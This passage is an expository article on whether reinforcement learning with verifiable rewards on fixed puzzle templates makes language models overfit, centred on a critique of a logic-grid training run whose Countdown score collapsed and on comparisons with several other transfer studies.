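# Overfitting to fixed problem templates in reinforcement learning for language models

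## What a fixed template is, and how reinforcement learning uses one

Template overfitting is a possible side effect of training language models to reason. After a model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, developers often train it further on problems in mathematics, programming or logic, where a program can check the answers, and reward it for those that pass. Many of these problems come from generators that produce one kind of puzzle with new names and numbers each time. This training usually makes the model better at the puzzle, but the model may also come to rely on whatever never varied during training, such as the layout of the clues or the form of the answer, and then do worse on tasks that look different.

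### Rewarding answers that a program can check

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the later training stages of an open language model. In that work, a function checks the model's answer to a problem and returns 10 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Training raises the average of that number, minus a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The function replaces a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers and can score them incorrectly.

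The number game Countdown illustrates the steps. Suppose the problem is to reach 94 using 4, 6 and 25, each exactly once, with ordinary arithmetic. The model writes eight complete answers, called rollouts, each including its working. The rollouts differ because the model samples its words with some randomness. Six of them end in 4 × 25 − 6. One ends in (25 − 6) × 4, which makes 76. The last ends in (25 − 4) × 4 + 6 + 4, which makes 94 but uses the 4 three times. A checker evaluates each expression, compares its numbers with those in the problem, and gives the six correct rollouts a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0. An update then adjusts the model's parameters to make the six rollouts slightly more probable and the other two slightly less.

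How much more or less depends on the algorithm. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains an extra network to estimate how well the model should expect to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

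A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

In the Countdown example, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.75 × 0.25, about 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433, or about +0.58, and each wrong one gets −0.75 / 0.433, or about −1.73. When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage. In a correct rollout, the tokens in the 4 × 25 step get +0.58, and so do those in the opening pleasantry and the answer tags.

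If all eight rollouts had been correct, the mean would have been 1, every difference from it would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the group. The same is true if all eight fail. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University report in *DAPO* (2025) that the number of problems with only correct rollouts keeps growing during training. They therefore kept sampling until they had filled the batch with problems that had both correct and incorrect rollouts. Adding this to their other changes raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 42 to 50 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), describe dividing by the standard deviation as a bias because it gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. For example, if seven of eight rollouts are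 correct, the single failure gets an advantage of about −2.65.

### Four meanings of "template"

Papers on this subject use the word template loosely, and a result about one sort of template need not hold for another.

A problem template is the structure that all problems in a set share. Logic-grid puzzles, for example, have a rigid template. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small puzzle in which Peter, Eric and Arnold live in three houses in a row, and each has a different favourite drink (tea, water or milk). The clues are that Peter lives in the second house, and that Arnold is directly left of the water drinker, who is directly left of the milk drinker. The water drinker must therefore be in the middle house, which is Peter's. Arnold is in the first house and drinks tea, and Eric is in the third and drinks milk. Larger puzzles have more houses and attributes,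 but the solver still fills in a grid by elimination.

Knights and Knaves puzzles, also popular with researchers, are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In an example from *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave who had just said something true, which is impossible. So Zoey is the knave and Oliver is the knight. These puzzles have almost nothing in common with Countdown except that a program can check the answers.

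| | Logic grid | Knights and Knaves | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the problem supplies | Positions, attributes and clues | People and their statements | Numbers and a target |
| Typical reasoning | Eliminate arrangements until one is left | Assume a role and look for a contradiction | Try combinations of operations |
| Answer | A completed grid | A role for each person | One arithmetic expression |
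| Correct answers | One | One | Often several |

A prompt wrapper is the fixed text around the problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known one, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train a model called R1-Zero. The wrapper presents a conversation between a user and an assistant, and specifies one pair of tags for the reasoning and another for the answer. The reward for using the reasoning tags counted as much as the reward for a correct answer. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, so about 5.3 million rollouts used the same wrapper. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

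The wrapper can greatly change a model's score even before any reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model (one that has only been pretrained), on the same questions from five mathematics benchmarks with and without wrappers. It averaged 38.2% with no wrapper, 26.5% with the usual wrapper for Qwen models, and 0.0% with DeepSeek's. Yet almost all existing work trains with a single reasoning format per run, according to *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

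The answer format is the form in which the final answer must appear for the checker to accept it. DeepSeek asked for mathematical answers in a specified form, such as inside a box. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead requires a last line that begins with "Answer:" and forbids the box. *DAPO* changes the problems themselves to suit the checker. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c, so that all of the roughly 17,000 training problems have integer answers. A checker can miss a correct answer that is in the wrong format, which lowers the score. *Tulu 3* reports that a more forgiving way of extracting answers could raise scores on one mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points, since models often got the format wrong.

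Models that act as agents, for instance by repairing software, run inside a harness. This is the program that defines which tools the model can call, how it must write the calls, what it keeps in memory and when the episode stops. The correct repair for a bug might have to be written as a search-and-replace command in one coding harness and as a complete new version of the file in another.

A training run often fixes several of these at once. Li and colleagues' Countdown prompt contains a request for an equation from given numbers (problem template), an instruction to show work inside tags (prompt wrapper), and an example expression in answer tags (answer format). If a model trained only on this prompt later performs poorly, any of the three could be the cause.

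### What template overfitting is, and what it is not

In-domain tasks are the kind a model trained on, and out-of-domain tasks are any other kind. For a model trained on logic grids, new logic grids are in-domain, while Countdown and programming are out-of-domain. How different a task must be to count as out-of-domain is partly a matter of choice. *DeepSeekMath* trained on questions related to two English mathematics sets and counted all other benchmarks as out-of-domain, including Chinese mathematics. Scores on two Chinese benchmarks still rose, from 73.2% to 79.6% and from 84.6% to 88.8%, so narrow training does not always harm performance on other tasks. Even within a domain, training on some tasks may not improve others. Li and colleagues classify Countdown as mathematics, but when they trained a base model on a general set of mathematics problems, its score on MATH500, a standard test,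 rose from 56.4% to 76.0%, while its Countdown score fell from 1.05% to 0.04%.

Template overfitting is learning that depends on the training format, so that gains fail to carry over to other formats or performance in them gets worse. Suppose a model solves 60% of some class of problems before training, and 90% after training in the format it practised. If it still solves 60% in another format, the gain has not carried over, but if it now solves only 40%, training has done harm. A claim of harm needs stronger evidence than a claim that the gain did not carry over.

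Memorising individual problems is different from overfitting to a template. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured memorisation on Knights and Knaves puzzles in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*. They fine-tuned two models on example solutions (supervised learning, not RLVR) and then altered each training puzzle slightly, for example by replacing one person's statement so that the solution changed. Their memorisation score is the share of puzzles that a model solves as given but not after the alteration. The score reached about 50% on training puzzles with eight people. The same models improved on puzzles with numbers of people they had not trained on, so they had also learned something general about the game.

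A model with template overfitting could easily pass that test. It would solve the altered puzzle and any number of new ones, and would struggle only with problems that used comparable logic without the island setting. One of Xie and colleagues' alterations comes closer to testing for template overfitting. When they reversed the roles so that knights lied, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. This looks like template overfitting because the reversal changes a rule that every training puzzle had kept constant, but Xie and colleagues suspect the drop occurred because models associate the word "knight" with honesty.

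Test questions can also leak into training data, typically because a pretraining corpus included a public benchmark. Leakage inflates scores, so it does not directly explain a fall. But a model that recalled some answers before reinforcement learning and worked them out afterwards might score lower without being worse at the task.

Forgetting is the hardest to separate from template overfitting. *DeepSeekMath* reports a clear case of forgetting from an earlier stage of training. After a small model trained on code was then trained on mathematics, its score fell from 25.0% to 12.2% on one programming test and from 40.0% to 17.0% on another. When the code and mathematics were mixed in a single stage, the scores were 29.3% and 39.4%. The mathematics stage used 150 billion tokens from a broad corpus rather than one puzzle format, so a rigid template is unlikely to explain the drop. In principle,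 one can test for the difference by changing how the question is put, because a forgotten skill should be missing in every form, while a skill tied to a template should return, at least in part, in the familiar one.

### Why an endless supply of problems does not remove the risk

An obvious way to reduce overfitting is to train on more data, and a puzzle generator can supply an almost unlimited amount. Xie and colleagues estimate that their generator can produce about 10²⁴ distinct Knights-and-Knaves puzzles with eight people, of which around 30% have a unique solution. A model trained on newly generated puzzles would almost never be given the same one twice, so memorising them would not help it.

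The supply of problems is endless, but the problems vary only in some respects. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) define a verifiable environment as an input template, a problem generator and a verifier. In their sorting environment, the template is an instruction to sort some numbers in ascending order, the generator draws the numbers, and the verifier compares the model's output with that of a sorting program. The generator can keep drawing new numbers forever, but the template is written once and stays the same. Similarly, a Knights-and-Knaves generator varies the names, the number of people and the logic of their statements, but every puzzle is still about an island of truth-tellers and liars. A model that can do the logic only in that setting gets the same reward as a model that can do it anywhere, no matter how many puzzles the generator produces.

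Zeng and colleagues have some evidence that the variety of environments matters more than the number of problems. They trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, and accuracy on 50 unseen environments improved as the collection grew, even though a single environment already offers unlimited problems. This is a good reason to use many templates, but it does not establish that training on one template makes a model worse than it was before.

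The claim that a fixed template can cause overfitting rests on falling scores, which can have more than one explanation. When training on logic grids made a Countdown score rise and then fall, Li and colleagues suggested that the fixed format had led to overfitting. When training on puzzles and mathematics together made a programming score rise slightly and then drop, they called it catastrophic forgetting. The two curves have much the same shape, and the paper has no experiment that would justify explaining them differently. The most direct way to test whether the fixed format caused a drop would be to change the format while keeping the underlying problems, the amount of training and the strictness of the checker the same.

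## The first report: logic-grid training and the fall on Countdown

The suggestion that a fixed format makes a score rise and then fall comes from one training run that Li and colleagues reported in July 2025. They explained the large fall only briefly, and several other features of the run could have caused it.

### Training on logic grids

Li and colleagues started from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other was an instruct model, which Alibaba had trained further to follow instructions. The researchers trained each version with GRPO on one dataset at a time, then measured its scores in mathematics, programming and puzzles.

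One dataset consisted of about 2,400 logic grids from the website Logic Puzzle Baron. In a typical puzzle, the solver has to match five mobile apps to their developers, release months and download figures. Other puzzles are about tortoises, space probes or antique maps, but the structure hardly changes. There are three or four categories with four to seven entries each, and one category is usually a scale, such as months or prices. Most clues follow one of a few sentence patterns: "A came a month before B", "A is either C or D", or "one of A and B is C and the other is D". The stories also recur, and two of the antique-map puzzles share a shop, five publication years and four of their five subjects.

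The collection has no answer key, so Li and colleagues took the answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The reward was the share of blanks that the model filled correctly, so 12 correct entries in a puzzle with 15 blanks would earn 0.8. Training went through the whole set 25 times. In total, the model was given a puzzle about 60,000 times and produced a group of rollouts each time.

During this training, the instruct model's score on Countdown first rose from 24.35%, then fell to 2.47%. Li and colleagues wrote that the decline "may stem from" the "relatively fixed problem format" of the logic grids, which might constrain how the model approaches Countdown. They did not test this explanation by training on the same puzzles in a different format.

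The fall is too large to be explained by which Countdown problems happened to be in the test. Another Countdown score in the paper is 0.04%, which is possible only with at least about 2,200 graded answers. With that many answers, random variation in the choice of problems would typically move a score of 24% by about one percentage point. Training therefore changed the model in some way that still has to be explained.

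### Results that complicate the story

Li and colleagues also trained both models on Knights and Knaves, and on the two puzzle sets together. They tested the models' logic-grid solving on ZebraLogic, a separate set of these puzzles, and their programming on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks.

| Model and training data | Countdown | MATH500 | ZebraLogic | Knights and Knaves | HumanEval | MBPP |
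|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before training | 1.05 | 56.40 | 0.27 | 17.86 | 70.12 | 64.80 |
| Base, logic grids | 7.40 | 69.00 | 34.60 | 16.60 | 74.40 | 61.60 |
| Base, Knights and Knaves | 19.36 | 68.40 | 30.69 | 94.29 | 60.37 | 51.80 |
| Base, both | 10.81 | 67.60 | 34.66 | 89.29 | 78.70 | 64.00 |
| Instruct, before training | 24.35 | 69.00 | 31.50 | 10.14 | 82.93 | 62.80 |
| Instruct, logic grids | 2.47 | 69.40 | 36.20 | 14.00 | 70.70 | 63.80 |
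| Instruct, Knights and Knaves | 33.95 | 73.20 | 17.91 | 99.14 | 74.39 | 62.80 |
| Instruct, both | 30.30 | 72.40 | 36.62 | 83.29 | 80.49 | 62.00 |

*Scores in percent.*

The base model got better at Countdown after training on the same logic grids. This need not contradict the instruct model's result, because the base model started at 1%, so its score could hardly fall, and both models scored below 10% after training. But the evidence of harm on Countdown comes only from the instruct model.

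The harm was also narrow. The instruct model's score on MATH500 hardly changed, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition stayed at 13.33%, or four problems out of 30. Its average over the three mathematics tests fell from 35.56% to 28.41%, entirely because of Countdown. In programming, its HumanEval score fell by 12 points, while its MBPP score rose by one. If the model had started applying the grid format to its reasoning in general, its MATH500 score should have fallen too.

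The Knights and Knaves result is the hardest to reconcile with the format explanation. Those puzzles are at least as rigid as logic grids, since every one has the same island, the same two kinds of people and the same question. Yet training on them raised the instruct model's Countdown score by almost 10 points, so a rigid format is not enough to lower the score. Knights and Knaves and logic grids may teach different habits. Trying out a role in Knights and Knaves and going back if it fails resembles trying out sums in Countdown, whereas solving a logic grid is mostly elimination. This is plausible, but it attributes the drop to the solution method rather than the format. If it is right, training on elimination puzzles in a hundred different formats might lower the score just as much.

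The same Knights-and-Knaves training cut the instruct model's ZebraLogic score from 31.50% to 17.91%, even though one would expect a logic test to benefit more than Countdown from practice in logic. Training on logic grids also did not help much with Knights and Knaves, where the instruct model gained about four points and the base model lost one.

When trained on both puzzle sets, the instruct model kept most of the gain on Countdown and reached its best score on ZebraLogic. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller losses in programming to the diversity of the combined data, which could also explain the Countdown result. But training on Knights and Knaves alone raises the Countdown score, so its benefit could be outweighing the harm from ZebraLogic. Testing whether variety protects the score would require a third dataset that neither helps nor harms Countdown when used alone.

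Li and colleagues also used the rigidity of training data to explain other results. They thought that puzzle training hurt programming performance because the puzzles' fixed format did not match what coding tasks require. They described code data as rigid too. When they trained the base model on programming problems, its MATH500 score dropped from 56.4% to 50.8%.

### Repetition and wrong labels

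The 25 passes over a small set could explain the fall on Countdown, since a model that sees the same puzzle that often may start to memorise it. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured the effect of repetition on Qwen2.5 models that they trained on mathematics with GRPO. They kept the total amount of training fixed and varied only the number of distinct problems, so smaller sets were repeated more often. They ran each configuration three times. The error on new mathematics problems did not get significantly worse up to 25 passes, but at 100 passes the models clearly overfitted.

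*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a milder problem. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made 20 passes through the training problems of the MATH benchmark. At first it improved on both these problems and new ones. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while its accuracy on new ones stayed at about 72%. On two other mathematics benchmarks, the later passes barely improved accuracy on a single attempt and lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. The model was using fewer ways of solving each problem. That could matter for Countdown, where the solver often has to try many combinations.

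In both studies, accuracy on a single attempt at worst levelled off after about as many passes as Li and colleagues used. But both measured the effect of repetition only within mathematics, and repetition might do more damage to a different kind of task. A program can generate unlimited logic grids, so it would be easy to test this by training for the same number of steps in the same format without reusing a puzzle. If performance on Countdown still fell, repetition could not be the reason.

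Wrong labels are another possibility, since DeepSeek-R1 presumably got some of the puzzles wrong. Several earlier papers had reported that bad labels hardly harm reinforcement learning. But Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset were in fact right. They removed these and retrained a Qwen mathematics model. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy was 1.5% lower when a tenth of the labels were wrong and 9.8% lower when all of them were. They also corrected 600 training examples for writing database queries, 62% of which had contained errors. Models trained on the uncorrected version did 5–12% worse.

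These losses are much smaller than the fall on Countdown. Zhu and Kang did see a collapse when they used random integers as labels, which left the model 6.7–27.8% below its starting point. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes are unlikely to be that bad, because a solution that mixes up two tortoises can still have most of its cells right, and the reward gave credit for each correct cell. The instruct model also improved on ZebraLogic, which would be surprising if most of its training labels had been nonsense. To test this, one could use a constraint solver to work out the correct answer to each puzzle from its clues, then train again with those answers and everything else unchanged.

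### The partial reward

Rewarding each correct cell can also reinforce the reasoning behind incorrect ones. Suppose four rollouts for a 15-blank puzzle fill in 3, 6, 6 and 9 blanks correctly. Their rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, and the GRPO formula gives the last one an advantage of about +1.41. All its tokens become more probable, including the reasoning that led to six wrong entries. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of their reward: it treats all the cells in an answer alike, so it cannot penalise the wrong ones specifically. A model that learns to fill in most of a grid correctly may be learning to guess. Guessing would earn no reward in Countdown, where an expression either makes the target or does not.

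Li and colleagues compared four rewards on logic grids, this time with the base model. With the partial reward, accuracy on the puzzles peaked at 38.63% after 200 steps and then declined slightly. Adding a bonus for using the reasoning tags made accuracy rise more slowly at first but end higher. An all-or-nothing reward failed completely because the model almost never filled in a whole grid correctly and so had little to learn from. They stopped that run after 200 steps, by which time the model's score on MATH500 had fallen from 56.4% to 41.8% and its programming scores had also dropped.

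With the partial reward, the base model's score on MATH500 rose to 69.0%, as the table shows. With the other reward it fell, even though the puzzles and their format were the same. Performance on other tasks can therefore collapse after training on rigid puzzles for a reason unrelated to their rigidity. This is not evidence that the partial reward caused the fall on Countdown, since that reward gave the best mathematics scores of the four. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the puzzles' rigidity, one could train the instruct model with each reward on grids small enough for it to solve completely a good part of the time. If Countdown fell only with partial credit, the reward would be the cause.

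The fourth reward rescaled the partial reward to run from −1 to 1, so 0.6 became 0.2 and 0.4 became −0.2. Li and colleagues report that it eventually did better than the plain partial reward, and they say this is because it amplifies differences between answers. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels any such rescaling, so the best rollout in the example above would again get +1.41. Unless the two runs differed in some unreported detail, the gap between them must be mostly chance.

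### Answers the checker could not read

A model can solve a Countdown problem and still score zero if its answer is in the wrong format. After thousands of updates on logic grids, the instruct model might have started putting a table or a list between the answer tags. It might also have written a full equation, such as 4 × 25 − 6 = 94. The prompt asks for an equation, but its example is an expression with no equals sign, and a strict checker could reject anything else.

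Scores in this paper can depend on whether the checker finds an answer. Li and colleagues mention that no answer could be extracted from some of the base model's outputs, and this seems to have lowered its score on ZebraLogic, which requires the completed grid in a structured data format called JSON. The base model began at 0.27%. Training on Knights and Knaves raised its score to 30.69%, and training on programming problems raised it to 31.24%, although neither training set contains logic grids. The base model could probably already solve many of these puzzles and learned to write the answer in the required format, since practice in programming is unlikely to have taught it to solve almost a third of them from scratch. The instruct model, which could already follow such formatting instructions, scored 31.50% without any of this training.

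If a change in presentation can add 30 points to one score, it can also explain a 22-point drop in another. The stable MATH500 score is some evidence against this explanation. That test also requires the final answer inside answer tags, so the instruct model had not forgotten how to use them. But it may have had trouble only with the kind of answer that Countdown requires.

This explanation is the easiest to check because it requires no new training. One could sort the failures in the saved Countdown outputs from before and after training into those with no readable expression, those that use the wrong numbers, and those that miss the target. A rise in the first group would point to presentation. That would still be template overfitting by the definition used here, since the model would have overfit to an answer format, but it would be much less worrying because the model would not have lost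 any ability to reason. Li and colleagues found elsewhere in the paper that changing only the prompt wrapper can move a trained model's scores by tens of points, so an effect of this size would not be surprising.

### Forgetting

Training on one task changes parameters that the model also uses for others, so some skills may suffer whether or not the training data are rigid. *RLoop* (2025) tracked which problems a model could solve at different points in an RLVR run. Throughout the run, the model learned to solve new problems and lost the ability to solve old ones. Early in training the gains exceeded the losses, so the validation score rose. Later the losses caught up, and the score stalled or fell. The instruct model's Countdown curve has this shape, which can be explained without a fixed template.

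Performance in other domains can also fall when the training problems are varied rather than drawn from a single rigid type of puzzle. Li and colleagues trained both models on DeepScaleR, a broad collection of mathematics problems, and mathematics improved but programming ability dropped significantly. Tan and colleagues trained on a large set of mathematics problems with duplicates removed, and their larger models got worse at logic grids. All the problems in such a run may still share a prompt wrapper and an answer format, so these results do not rule out every kind of template as a cause.

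Forgetting does not fully explain the results either. It does not account for why performance on Countdown collapsed while performance on MATH500 stayed the same, or why Knights and Knaves had the opposite effect. Another result in the paper makes the pattern even harder to explain. When Li and colleagues trained on Countdown itself, the base model got worse at programming while the instruct model stayed fairly stable, which they took as a sign that earlier instruction training makes a model more robust. But with logic grids, the instruct model was the one that lost its skill at Countdown.

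One way to distinguish forgetting from dependence on the format would be to disguise Countdown as a logic grid. The puzzle could describe a shopkeeper with three numbered cards, give the target as one of the clues, and provide a table for the order of the cards and the operations between them. The instruct model would attempt both versions before and after training. A drop on the plain version alone would point to the format, and an equal drop on both would point to forgetting. One could also rewrite the training puzzles in many formats and train for just as long, stopping when the model had moved equally far from its starting point. If forgetting caused the original drop, Countdown performance should fall about as much as before, but if the format caused it, the fall should be smaller.

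### One run and one family of models

Li and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the Countdown score might vary by an unknown amount if they trained with a different random seed. The large number of test problems reduces only the error in measuring one trained model. Two rewards that should have been equivalent gave different results, which suggests that the variation between runs is not negligible. A fall of 22 points still seems too large to attribute easily to chance, but smaller differences, such as the four points between the combined data and Knights and Knaves alone, mean little without repeats.

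All the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which Li and colleagues attribute to limited hardware. They suggest that others try Llama and DeepSeek models.

The tables also contain some errors. For the instruct model trained on Knights and Knaves, the paper gives a programming average of 62.60%, but the two scores behind it, 74.39% and 62.80%, average 68.60%. Training on the combined puzzle sets gives an average of 71.25%, so the error inflates the gain from combining them from about 2.7 points to about 8.7. For the base model trained on Knights and Knaves, the AIME 2024 score is 20.00% in one table and 10.00% in another, a difference of three problems. Neither error affects the Countdown result.

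The closest thing to a follow-up is *When Domains Interact* (2026), which used GRPO to train models on one or two domains at a time, chosen from mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. The effects of one domain on another were asymmetric and depended on the order of training. This asymmetry is consistent with Li and colleagues' uneven results, but the study did not repeat their experiment of training on Logic Puzzle Baron and then testing on Countdown.

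## How scores on other tasks move during training in other studies

Li and colleagues' Countdown scores rose and then collapsed. Four other studies tracked scores on other tasks during training and found different patterns. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics, and its scores on other tasks fell slowly but steadily. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained models to work out what the characters in a story believe, and scores on other tasks stayed flat. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained on Knights and Knaves and tested on mathematics, where scores kept rising. Scores on other tasks also kept rising in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, in which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained on a single mathematics problem.

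| Shape | Study | Model | Training | Scores on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise, then fall | Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | About 2,400 logic grids, 25 passes | Countdown rose from 24.35%, then fell to 2.47% |
| Steady fall | Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,000 mathematics problems, 1,200 steps | Average change of −0.31 points at step 100 and −1.47 at step 1,200 |
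| Flat | Sarangi and Salam | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 900 questions per dataset, 10 passes | 56.9–61.8% on OpenToM, against 59.2% before training |
| Continued rise | Xie, Gao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Under 5,000 Knights and Knaves puzzles, 3,600 steps | Two mathematics competitions up by 125% and 38% in relative terms |
| Continued rise | Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | One geometry problem, 2,000 steps | Average of six mathematics tests up 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 |

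This sample is too small to show how common each shape is. All five models are Qwen models or derive from one, and researchers choose which runs to publish. But the table shows that training on one kind of problem does not always make scores on other tasks rise and then fall.

### A slow decline during mathematics training

Hu and colleagues trained their model with GRPO on 64 problems per step and saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, every 100 steps. They tested each checkpoint on four mathematics benchmarks and twelve others covering programming, medicine, law, finance and fact checking.

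| Training step | 100 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.74 | +2.07 | +4.14 | +4.53 | +4.15 | +5.26 | +4.72 |
| Other domains | −0.31 | −0.47 | −0.86 | −0.92 | −1.33 | −1.43 | −1.47 |

*Change in accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points.*

The change in other domains was negative at all twelve checkpoints and statistically significant from step 200. Hu and colleagues explain the growing gap between the two rows as overfitting to mathematics. Repetition cannot fully explain the decline, because most of it happened during the first pass through the data, which took about 600 steps. A rigid problem template is also an unlikely cause, since the 40,000 problems came from a broad collection, though they may still have shared a prompt wrapper and an answer format.

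The average combines gains and losses on tasks outside mathematics. After two passes, accuracy had fallen from 52.0% to 46.9% on a finance benchmark and from 11.2% to 6.9% on BigCodeBench, a programming test. But it had risen from 61.6% to 64.6% on questions about medical research and from 17.5% to 20.0% on LiveCodeBench, another programming test.

The size of the decline is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues trained their main mathematics model for one pass, and it finished 1.81 points lower in other domains, about twice the loss at step 600 in the table. The two models differ even more on MATH-500, which should be in-domain for both. The main model improved from 84.2% to 87.1%, while the table's model had dropped to 73.0% by the middle of its first pass. The table's model improved on the other three mathematics tests, so its drop on MATH-500 may be due more to how it presented its answers,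 or how the researchers graded them, than to its ability.

When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, its average score in other domains rose by 1.41 points. Its score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its score on the programming test MBPP fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Mathematics problems cannot have taught the model that much medicine, so it probably learned to finish with an answer that the checker could read, as Li and colleagues' base model seems to have done on ZebraLogic.

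Comparisons of finished models also show weak transfer on average. Hu and colleagues compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere, where changes ranged from −27.89 to +24.34. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* covers more than 20 models and reports that most models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other domains. In its controlled experiments, models kept their general abilities better when they trained on their own outputs, as in RLVR, than when they imitated solutions from another source.

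### Flat scores on theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, including when they are wrong. In a classic test, someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the test-taker has to say where the owner will look for it. Sarangi and Salam trained seven models, one on each combination of three datasets of such questions. Accuracy on the training datasets kept rising over the ten passes. For models trained on a single dataset, it rose from 44.4% to 82.9% on HiToM, from 27.0% to 91.5% on FANToM, and from 57.5% to 85.1% on ExploreToM. Accuracy on datasets a model had not trained on, including OpenToM, hardly changed.

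The OpenToM test had 600 questions, so chance would typically shift a score by about two points. A decline as small as the one in Hu and colleagues' run could look like no change, though a collapse like the one on Countdown would have been obvious.

HiToM's stories all come from templates, whereas FANToM consists of natural-sounding conversations, and the ExploreToM stories that Sarangi and Salam used are narratives written with the help of a language model. The models trained on only one of these datasets scored almost the same on OpenToM (59.9%, 59.9% and 60.0%). If rigid templates were what prevented transfer, the model trained on HiToM should have done worse than the other two.

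Other results do suggest that the models learned the format. HiToM questions come in four orders. A first-order question asks where Anna thinks the object is, and a fourth-order question asks where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks David thinks it is. Before training, the model got 65.8% of first-order questions and 34.2% of fourth-order questions right. After training on the first three orders, it got 73.3% of first-order questions and 94.2% of fourth-order questions right, so the hardest questions had become the easiest despite being absent from training. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model was exploiting patterns in the templated stories. They do not identify the pattern, but the more deeply nested beliefs may tend to point to the same hiding place. A model trained only on fourth-order questions dropped to 35.0% on first-order ones, as we would expect if it had learned a shortcut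 that works only for complicated questions.

Changing the form of the answer also removed the gain. After training on FANToM, the model answered over 90% of FANToM's two-choice questions correctly. But when it had to list the characters who knew something in the same kind of conversation, it scored 40.9%, down from 43.0% before training. This is template overfitting in the mild sense, since the gain did not carry over but the model lost little.

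### Puzzles that helped with mathematics

A rigid problem format does not seem to be enough on its own to cause harm. Xie, Gao and colleagues trained a model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, which have such a format, with three to seven people in each puzzle. At eight puzzles per step, the model went through the training set about six times. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 19% to 89%. Its accuracy also improved by 125% on problems from AIME and by 38% on problems from AMC, an easier competition. These are relative gains, so the AIME gain may be small in absolute terms. For example, a rise from 4% to 9% would also be a 125% improvement.

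Xie, Gao and colleagues believe that the model learned abstract ways of solving problems. Its answers also grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 in the first 1,000 steps. Longer answers might help with competition mathematics even if nothing specific to the puzzles carried over, although in another of their comparisons a model's answers kept getting longer without becoming more accurate. The rigid format did not prevent the improvement, but they tested transfer only to mathematics. Li and colleagues also saw mathematics improve after training on Knights and Knaves, but their instruct model's HumanEval score fell by more than eight points.

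Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *LogicPuzzleRL*, trained models on seven kinds of puzzle, separately and together, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. They report only final scores, so there is no training curve to classify. The average score rose from 44.51% before training to 48.17% after training on all seven kinds. Six of the seven models trained on one kind of puzzle also improved, by 0.4 to 2.3 points, while the model trained on logic grids fell to 43.95%.

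That exception seems to support Li and colleagues, but it depends on very few answers. The average gives every benchmark equal weight, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. After training, the logic-grid model solved three of them, down from four, and that one problem accounts for most of the drop in its average.

The gain from training on all seven puzzles has the same weakness, because it came mainly from three small tests: AIME, AMC and a set of Chinese university entrance questions, on which the score rose from 32.97% to 47.25%. Of the other four scores, one rose by 0.9 points and three fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points. All eight trained models did worse than the original on Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions. Wong and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence against severe harm, but only modest evidence of a general improvement in mathematics. *When RL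 Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also studies transfer from puzzles to mathematics, using a model from outside the Qwen family.

### Training on a single problem

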